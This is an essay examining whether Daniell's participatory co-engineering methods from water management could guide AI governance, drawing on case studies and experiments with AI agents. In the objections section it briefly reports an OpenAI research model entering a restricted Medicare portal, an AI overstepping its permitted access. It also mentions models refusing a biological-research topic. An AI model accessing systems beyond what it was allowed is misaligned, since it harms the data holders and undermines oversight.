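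In the review, Daniell and her co-authors mainly argue that research and design should include the social and ecological sides of these systems. They name social data requirements, end users' experience, sociopolitical and environmental impacts, and acceptability. These could matter in everyday use. Without social data such as household size, a smart meter may flag a home as wasteful when six people live there. An operator who receives forty false alarms a night will stop reading them, however accurate the sensors are on average. A family may refuse a meter whose readings reveal when nobody is at home.

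Daniell asks about the systems' environmental impact, including the materials used to build them and the energy and water used to run them. She also asks whether gains on a farm or in an agency lead to better and fairer results for the whole river basin, or for the world. This is the right question to ask about the irrigation network, where each field used less water but the river was no better off.

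The review calls this wider approach "vital" for sustainable change in water management. That is a reasonable expectation, but establishing it would require comparing systems whose designers considered these matters with similar systems whose designers did not.

Acceptability needs the most care, since an agency could treat it as a matter of persuading the public. Hassenforder and Ferrand (2024), in *Transformative Participation for Socio-Ecological Sustainability*, use the word "acceptology" for a limited participatory process that officials and experts hold to win acceptance for a decision they have already largely made.

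Daniell's own comments in the release go further than acceptability. She wants people to ask which cyber-physical systems they want and why, who will benefit, and how to "build or resist them better in different forms and communities", rather than treat these systems as an inevitable improvement. Refusal is therefore a possible answer. A consultation about details of the app's design would not meet her standard if nobody had asked whether the river should have the network at all.

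Daniell asks how people can resist a system but gives no rule for deciding when they should. Her remarks about scale suggest one reason to resist a system, that it helps its owner but leaves the basin as a whole worse off. For that reason, the grower on the imaginary river could oppose the network outright, or only the version without a cap on withdrawals. Either would be easier before the farmers signed a contract.

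### Talks, submissions and the 2025 report

Since becoming director, Daniell has mostly spoken about AI alongside other technologies. She sits on the advisory council for the World Economic Forum's annual list of ten emerging technologies and has joined panels about it. At the Forum's June 2024 meeting in Dalian, China, she said that new data centres would probably take "prime agricultural land" and need a great deal of water and energy, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetics at the World Economic Forum 'Summer Davos'* (2024). She also wanted to help people act responsibly while they are developing technologies. She said that start-up founders make small decisions every day, for example about their algorithms, that can make a large difference overall.

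She returned for the launch of the next list in Tianjin, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Convergence, trust, technology and cybernetics at the World Economic Forum* (2025). In 2026 she discussed that year's list and how governments, businesses and communities can prepare for the changes. ANU says she spoke on another panel about AI, automation and the future of work. These public remarks are brief, and the most specific concern land, water and energy, the subjects closest to her earlier research.

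*Artificial Intelligence for People* is longer, but it is not Daniell's work. The School wrote it with the Australian-French Association for Research and Innovation (AFRAN) for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its coordinator was Sarah Vallée, an AI specialist on secondment to the School in a post sponsored by the French foreign ministry. The report credits substantive contributions to the media scholar Daniel Binns, the economist Emmanuelle Walkowiak and Lorenn Ruster, a doctoral student at the School. It thanks Daniell, who headed both organisations, for "input, advice and feedback". She was presumably content with the report, but it would not be fair to quote its recommendations as hers.

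The ANU School of Cybernetics and AFRAN recommend developing AI in the public interest through more interdisciplinary work, more diverse developers and training data, and attention to environmental impact. They want applications to be chosen to meet real needs, and Indigenous communities to be more involved. Their recommendations for the workplace are research on how firms adopt AI, a survey of workers, and training to help workers understand the tools. They also propose a marketplace where artists and cultural institutions could license their work for AI training, and shared "innovation commons" to spread the benefits across borders.

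The case studies behind these recommendations came largely from projects that AFRAN funded and from members who answered a call for contributions. They show what French and Australian researchers were doing, but are weak support for general advice. One is a trial in Canberra that fitted 30,000 streetlights with remote controls and dimmed them to match people's needs. The report records the savings in carbon emissions and light pollution, but not whether anyone asked residents how much dimming they wanted.

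The report is more specific about participation where it summarises the School's October 2024 submission on the Australian government's proposed "mandatory guardrails" for AI. The School recommended working with First Nations leaders and technologists from the early stages of design. It said that any proposal to use Indigenous knowledge should be led by Indigenous people and include rigorous consultation with the community. This advice covers who should be involved, when they should join and who should lead, which is the kind of detail that Barreteau, Bots and Daniell had asked of organisers in 2010. The School also wanted the definition of high-risk AI to take account of environmental harm.

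Ruster's research has the clearest connection to Daniell's methods, and ANU lists her as a co-investigator on a project that Daniell led in 2023. Ruster uses intervention research, as Daniell did in the Hawkesbury, and works alongside start-up founders as they build AI products. One of her tools, the Dignity Lens, distinguishes promoting people's dignity from preventing and repairing harm to it. She first used it to assess Australian government documents on AI ethics, which seldom mentioned dignity, and then to review decisions made during the development of a classification algorithm. She has also designed short exercises in which founders compare their past decisions with their company's values. These exercises are for individual founders, however, and do not involve outsiders in deciding what a company builds.

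### Where Daniell connects the two fields herself

Daniell comes closest to connecting her water methods to AI in her sole-authored opening chapter of *Transformative Participation for Socio-Ecological Sustainability*. The book is about CoOPLAGE, a set of participation tools that a Montpellier research group has developed over 20 years, first for water management. One of the book's editors is Nils Ferrand, whose definition of participatory modelling Daniell used in her early work.

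Daniell herself connects her water methods to cybernetics in print. She calls CoOPLAGE "particularly cybernetic" because it includes a participatory process for designing the participatory process. Two of its tools, PrePar and CreaWAG, help groups plan their own processes and build their own models. Designing a process this way is very close to co-engineering, and Daniell cites her 2012 book when she lists the "collaborative engineering of participatory processes" among the main families of participatory practice.

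In the chapter, Daniell presents AI as an aid to participation, suggesting that real-time monitoring and AI-based alerts could inform participants and help them check results afterwards. One of her examples is the Lower Hawkesbury, the site of her Australian trial. Peter Coad, a co-author of her 2010 paper, and three colleagues later combined an automated monitoring buoy there with an artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, to help manage algal blooms. Daniell notes that this monitoring and the participatory work "co-exist" in the estuary. She does not describe stakeholders deciding whether to have the buoy or how many false alarms to tolerate.

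Using participation to govern AI is a different proposal, and the evidence for it is thinner. In 2019 she and her co-authors asked for "diverse perspectives from the breadth of the system", but they did not mention co-engineering, participatory modelling or her water research. Her questions about which systems people want, and whether to resist them, clearly call for public involvement, but in the release she does not propose a method for answering them. A biography from the International Federation for Systems Research (IFSR) lists her interest in AI and her expertise in participatory methods in neighbouring sentences, but does not apply those methods to AI.

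The Hawkesbury work and the 2019 questions both start with what the situation is and what people want from it, and measurement comes later. It is reasonable to infer that Daniell's experience with rivers influenced how she thinks about AI. But she does not propose in any of these works that developers, regulators and affected people should co-engineer decisions about an AI system.

In the CoOPLAGE chapter, Daniell also writes that the tools are strongly based on Elinor Ostrom's work and oriented towards common-pool resources, such as rivers and fisheries, which many people use and can exhaust. She thinks this "may work against some elements of easy translation to completely different systems", at least in the short term. She was discussing what CoOPLAGE might learn from fields such as health care and the design of educational spaces, and did not mention AI at that point. An irrigation network,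 where the farmers and the oyster grower depend on the same river, would be fairly close to the tools' original uses, but the people a hiring program turns down share no such resource and may never learn of one another's existence.

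## What co-engineering can and cannot do for AI governance

Anyone who wants to make a case for co-engineering in AI governance has to piece it together from Daniell's water research. A reconstruction might run as follows:

1. No single organisation has all the knowledge and authority that a good decision about an AI system requires.
2. Involving the people whom the system affects can make the decision better or fairer.
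3. Whoever organises that involvement influences what comes out of it.
4. Therefore the organisers should plan how they will bargain with one another, and should disclose what they settle.

Daniell and colleagues suggested something close to this conclusion in the 2010 paper. They wrote that organisers may need protocols to make their decisions more transparent, and rules for starting and monitoring changes of plan. They were writing about water and did not test the suggestion. Several recent studies of AI are relevant to the premises, but none tested her method.

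### Dispersed knowledge, less dispersed authority

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American public systems: an Allegheny County tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, facial recognition used by the Detroit police, and surveillance technology in Oakland.

The Allegheny case supports the claim about knowledge. The county's tool produces a score when someone reports a family to the child welfare hotline. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis that found the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which the county took reports further. Hotline workers cut the disparity to 9% by looking at the whole situation and allowing for the model's limits. They evidently knew things that the developers had not built into the tool.

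Those with authority over a decision may have no reason to bargain with the people it affects. The Detroit police signed their facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. They needed a supplier, but not the residents' consent. On the Hawkesbury, the council had a reason to bargain because it could not pay for its plan without the state agencies. A company that releases a general-purpose model may need even fewer people's consent than the Detroit police did.

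### Whether involvement helps

The most direct evidence that participation improves decisions concerns staff. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies from logistics, agriculture and clinical decision support, which suggest that involving frontline users can improve performance and reveal risks that developers miss. But frontline users are usually employees, and a nurse who uses a program has different interests from the patient it assesses.

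Members of the public can also contribute. *Knowing when and when not to use AI* (Nickels, 2026) describes an Australian panel of 25 people, aged 19 to 68, who took part in workshops and gave written responses. Researchers at Swinburne University of Technology hosted the panel with the telecommunications company Telstra. Two thirds of the participants felt pressure either to use AI or to avoid it. Participants valued judgement about when to use or reject AI above knowing how it works, and most thought the public had too little input. Developers would struggle to learn this from usage statistics. But the panel was small, its members may have been unusually interested in AI, and its findings will inform a national study rather than a decision about any particular system.

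Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a much larger experiment. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. They recruited 746 Americans, each of whom helped divide three AI safety budgets, using a different process each time. In one process, the participant joined the discussion directly. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the first two about equally fair.

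Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire they gave after each process, but on the ten-point scale the agents recovered only a little over half. More importantly, "direct discussion" consisted of one human and four AI agents playing other people, so the experiment cannot show how agents compare with a real public meeting. None of the budgets took effect, either. The study gives good evidence that people like to speak for themselves, but little evidence about whether AI policy improves when they do.

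### How organisers influence the result

The same researchers provide unusually clear evidence for the third premise, because they could rerun a discussion thousands of times. In 5,947 deliberations, AI agents represented simulated people with different preferences for a budget. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what a person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

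Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gave 25 to each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

A person had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four rival models. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. Participants may learn to exploit some of these advantages, but whoever runs the process chooses the speaking order and can choose the models.

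Organisers also control what participants discuss. The researchers first tried open-ended discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents, but the simulated participants agreed as soon as they could in all 1,000 runs, so the team switched to dividing a fixed budget, which forced a conflict. They then lost 53 of 6,000 planned deliberations because models refused to discuss biological research. In a public consultation, a model supplier's content rules could keep a topic off the agenda in the same way.

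Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could deliberate using confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This might make the debate better informed, but the people represented could not check whether their agents had argued well, so they would have to trust whoever supplied the agents and the information.

The hosts of the Australian panel wanted to understand how people were adapting to AI, but the participants asked for accountability from the organisations that develop and use it, and for public forums where people could be heard. The national study that follows will examine what capabilities people need to live with AI. This is a worthwhile subject, but a demand that organisations behave differently does not fit easily into research on what the public should learn. The panel's lead, Dominique Carlon, did at least report that the panel's clearest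 message was the wish for a meaningful say.

At a more basic level, Allegheny County's organisers influenced who counted as the community. The county wrote that engagement had been a priority and mentioned six project meetings. Pandey and Saxena found that the stakeholders were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents listed affected families as participants. The objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children never appeared in the official documents as a question about its design.

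Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". An institution can account only for what it records, and it chooses the categories for that record before anyone speaks. The categories usually include worries about data security, but a demand not to use the system at all often fits none of them, so it goes unrecorded even if every official involved is sincere.

Their method shows what institutions wrote, which may not include everything people said in the meetings. For the Detroit council's debate, they rely on a report by the broadcaster WDET, which is weak evidence of what the council's own records left out. The finding about Allegheny is firmer because it rests on the county's own publications and evaluations.

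### Why disclosure is not enough

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it also requires that disclosure would make a difference. The legibility trap is a reason to doubt this, since officials who keep more detailed records under the same headings will still leave out the same objections.

Oakland did better because its residents had some power to use what they learned. Under a city ordinance, the council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before it approves surveillance technology, and must find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power of refusal that existed before any consultation, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the institution, and annual review. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged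 that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents it requested. Because all four conditions come from one city, the study cannot show which matter most.

Pandey and Saxena say one case would prove them wrong if it showed good co-design making a public AI system accountable to the community without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. To refute them, co-engineering would have to achieve this on its own.

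Disclosure may also make organisers less candid. The argument over the agency-only workshop on the Hawkesbury eased when the estuary manager admitted that he needed the agencies' money. He might have been more guarded if he had expected residents to read the minutes. Publishing decisions and reasons without a transcript is a sensible compromise, although people may be tempted to give respectable reasons instead of their real ones.

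### An invented example: assessing benefit claims

Suppose an agency paying disability benefits has a long backlog. It wants software that reads claims and medical reports, then recommends payment, refusal or a request for more evidence. The supplier wants a standard product it can sell elsewhere. A university wants to study the project. The three agree to involve the public and form a project team.

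During co-initiation, the university asks whether participants may recommend against using the software at all. The agency replies that its minister has promised a launch in July. The two agree that the public can propose limits on the system but cannot reject it. No claimants, staff who assess claims, or members of the tribunal that hears appeals are present.

In co-design, the supplier proposes an online survey, which would miss people who gave up on the online claim form. The university wants a random sample of claimants, including some the agency has refused, with their travel and care costs paid. The agency prefers charity staff, who know the system and can attend during the day. The team settles on eight charity workers and four claimants chosen by the charities.

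During co-implementation, the workshop participants ask for a person to review every refusal in full. The supplier says this would remove most of the savings. The team decides that an official will confirm each refusal, with a target of three minutes per case. Meanwhile, the agency has asked for a fraud score, which never came up in the workshops. The score could flag people who move house often, and nobody has invited them to the workshops.

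For their own evaluation, Daniell and colleagues used questions about who was designing the process, what their objectives, stakes and resources were, where they differed, and what had changed since the start. The benefits team could use similar questions to keep a public log:

| Phase | Decision | Rejected option and who wanted it | Reason | Who had no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-initiation | The public may limit the system but not reject it | A possible recommendation against any use (university) | The minister's launch date | Claimants, assessors, the tribunal |
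| Co-design | Eight charity workers and four claimants | A random sample of claimants (university) | Cost and time | Claimants with no link to a charity |
| Co-implementation | An official confirms refusals in about three minutes | Full review of each refusal (participants) | Loss of savings | Most people whose claims the software would refuse |
| Co-implementation | Add a fraud score | Discuss it at a workshop first (university) | Agency request after the agenda was set | People the score might flag |

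The timing of publication matters as much as the content. A claimants' group can ask for more places if the team publishes the second entry before the workshops, but can only complain if the team waits for the final report. Auditors could later check whether three minutes is long enough to read a medical report, and a journalist could ask whether the minister's date was ever realistic. The log should also include objections in people's own words, including demands to scrap the system, with the team's reply to each. Barreteau and colleagues would add instructions for questioning and revising the plan.

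Australian law will require a little of this disclosure from 10 December 2026. Privacy policies will then have to mention automated decisions that use personal information and may significantly affect someone's rights or interests, according to the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. A claimant could learn from such a policy that the agency uses software, but not who decided that the public could not reject the software.

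### Objections and replies

Co-engineering cannot stop developers from listening to participants and then doing as they like, since the members of a team can share only the power they have. Pandey and Saxena point out that early participatory design in Scandinavia relied on trade unions. In the UTOPIA project, workers had an agreement backed by union authority, so the employer had to take their views seriously. A public agency has leverage over a supplier until it signs the contract, which makes procurement a promising place for co-engineering. When a company decides alone whether to release a model, outsiders probably need a law or a licensing body to have any bargaining power.

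Scale is also a problem. A benefits system might judge a million people, and the invented team invited four claimants. Sampling helps, and AI agents might allow many more people to contribute. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that putting millions of agents into one discussion would strain computing power and make it hard to account for each contribution. They suggest having committees revise one another's proposals and limiting how often an agent can speak, but they have not tested either idea.

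Organisers cannot invite people nobody expects to be affected. Services Australia, for example, learned on 10 September 2026 that an OpenAI research model had entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal in June (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The agency would hardly have been on anyone's list of stakeholders for that model. At best, organisers can agree in advance how to notify and compensate such parties, and assign an independent body to defend their interests.

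Workshops are also slow. Preparation alone took about eight months on the Hawkesbury and seven in Bulgaria, and a supplier could replace its model before the first workshop. Some decisions would still hold, such as a rule that only a person may refuse a claim. Error rates and fraud thresholds would need checking again, so the team should agree at the start which updates are reason to bring participants back.

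Mushkani and colleagues build this into a five-phase lifecycle: co-framing, co-design, co-implementation, co-deployment and co-maintenance. It resembles Daniell's three phases but continues after launch. They would give communities a veto and pay for expenses such as childcare and travel. Their proposal came from a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 participants: nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. It is a useful plan, but they have not shown that it works, and most of the people who helped shape it were professionals.

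The hardest objection to answer is that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without affecting it. After years of campaigning, Detroit passed an ordinance in 2021 that required a public hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology. But it made an exception for emergencies, and the police could define what counted as one. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against facial recognition there, said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people for testimony without giving a substantive response harms them, apart from any harm the technology does.

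Researchers in participatory modelling have faced this criticism before. Maru et al., in *Taking ‘participatory’ in participatory modelling seriously*, reject calls to abandon participation, but want every claim that a project is participatory to be accompanied by critical reflection. That is good advice, but a team can reflect critically on an exclusion and still go ahead with it. Co-engineering might make the problem worse, because a careful log of who bargained for what would make a weak consultation look more respectable. If the agency will not change anything, it should say so and not invite people.

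### Using AI to build participatory models

Daniell suggests that AI could aid participation, but this is separate from letting people participate in governing AI. A river authority could use a chatbot to turn residents' comments into a simulation without letting the residents decide anything about the chatbot.

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of assistance with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems, one about pollution in a lake and one about a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market. Given a description of each problem, the model identified the problem's parts, added different points of view, combined them and wrote a simulation in Python. People checked each step and asked for corrections.

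The results were mostly usable after a few corrections. In the lake problem, the model at first treated a pollution threshold as a fixed constant, and its program contained three further errors. In the electricity problem, the first step needed one correction after a full description and four after a brief one, which is the kind residents are more likely to give. The researchers also knew what a complete answer should contain because they had written one in advance, and a team working on a real lake would not have such an answer. Newer models will probably make fewer coding mistakes, but they will still fill in missing information by guesswork.

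No actual stakeholders took part. The researchers chose two perspectives for the lake, "local community" and "environmental regulator", and at that step gave ChatGPT only the names. ChatGPT treated the local community as industry and agriculture seeking economic benefits from activities that pollute the lake. The researchers' checks did not flag this because the model was consistent with the problem they had set, but someone who swims in the lake might have noticed that it left swimmers out.
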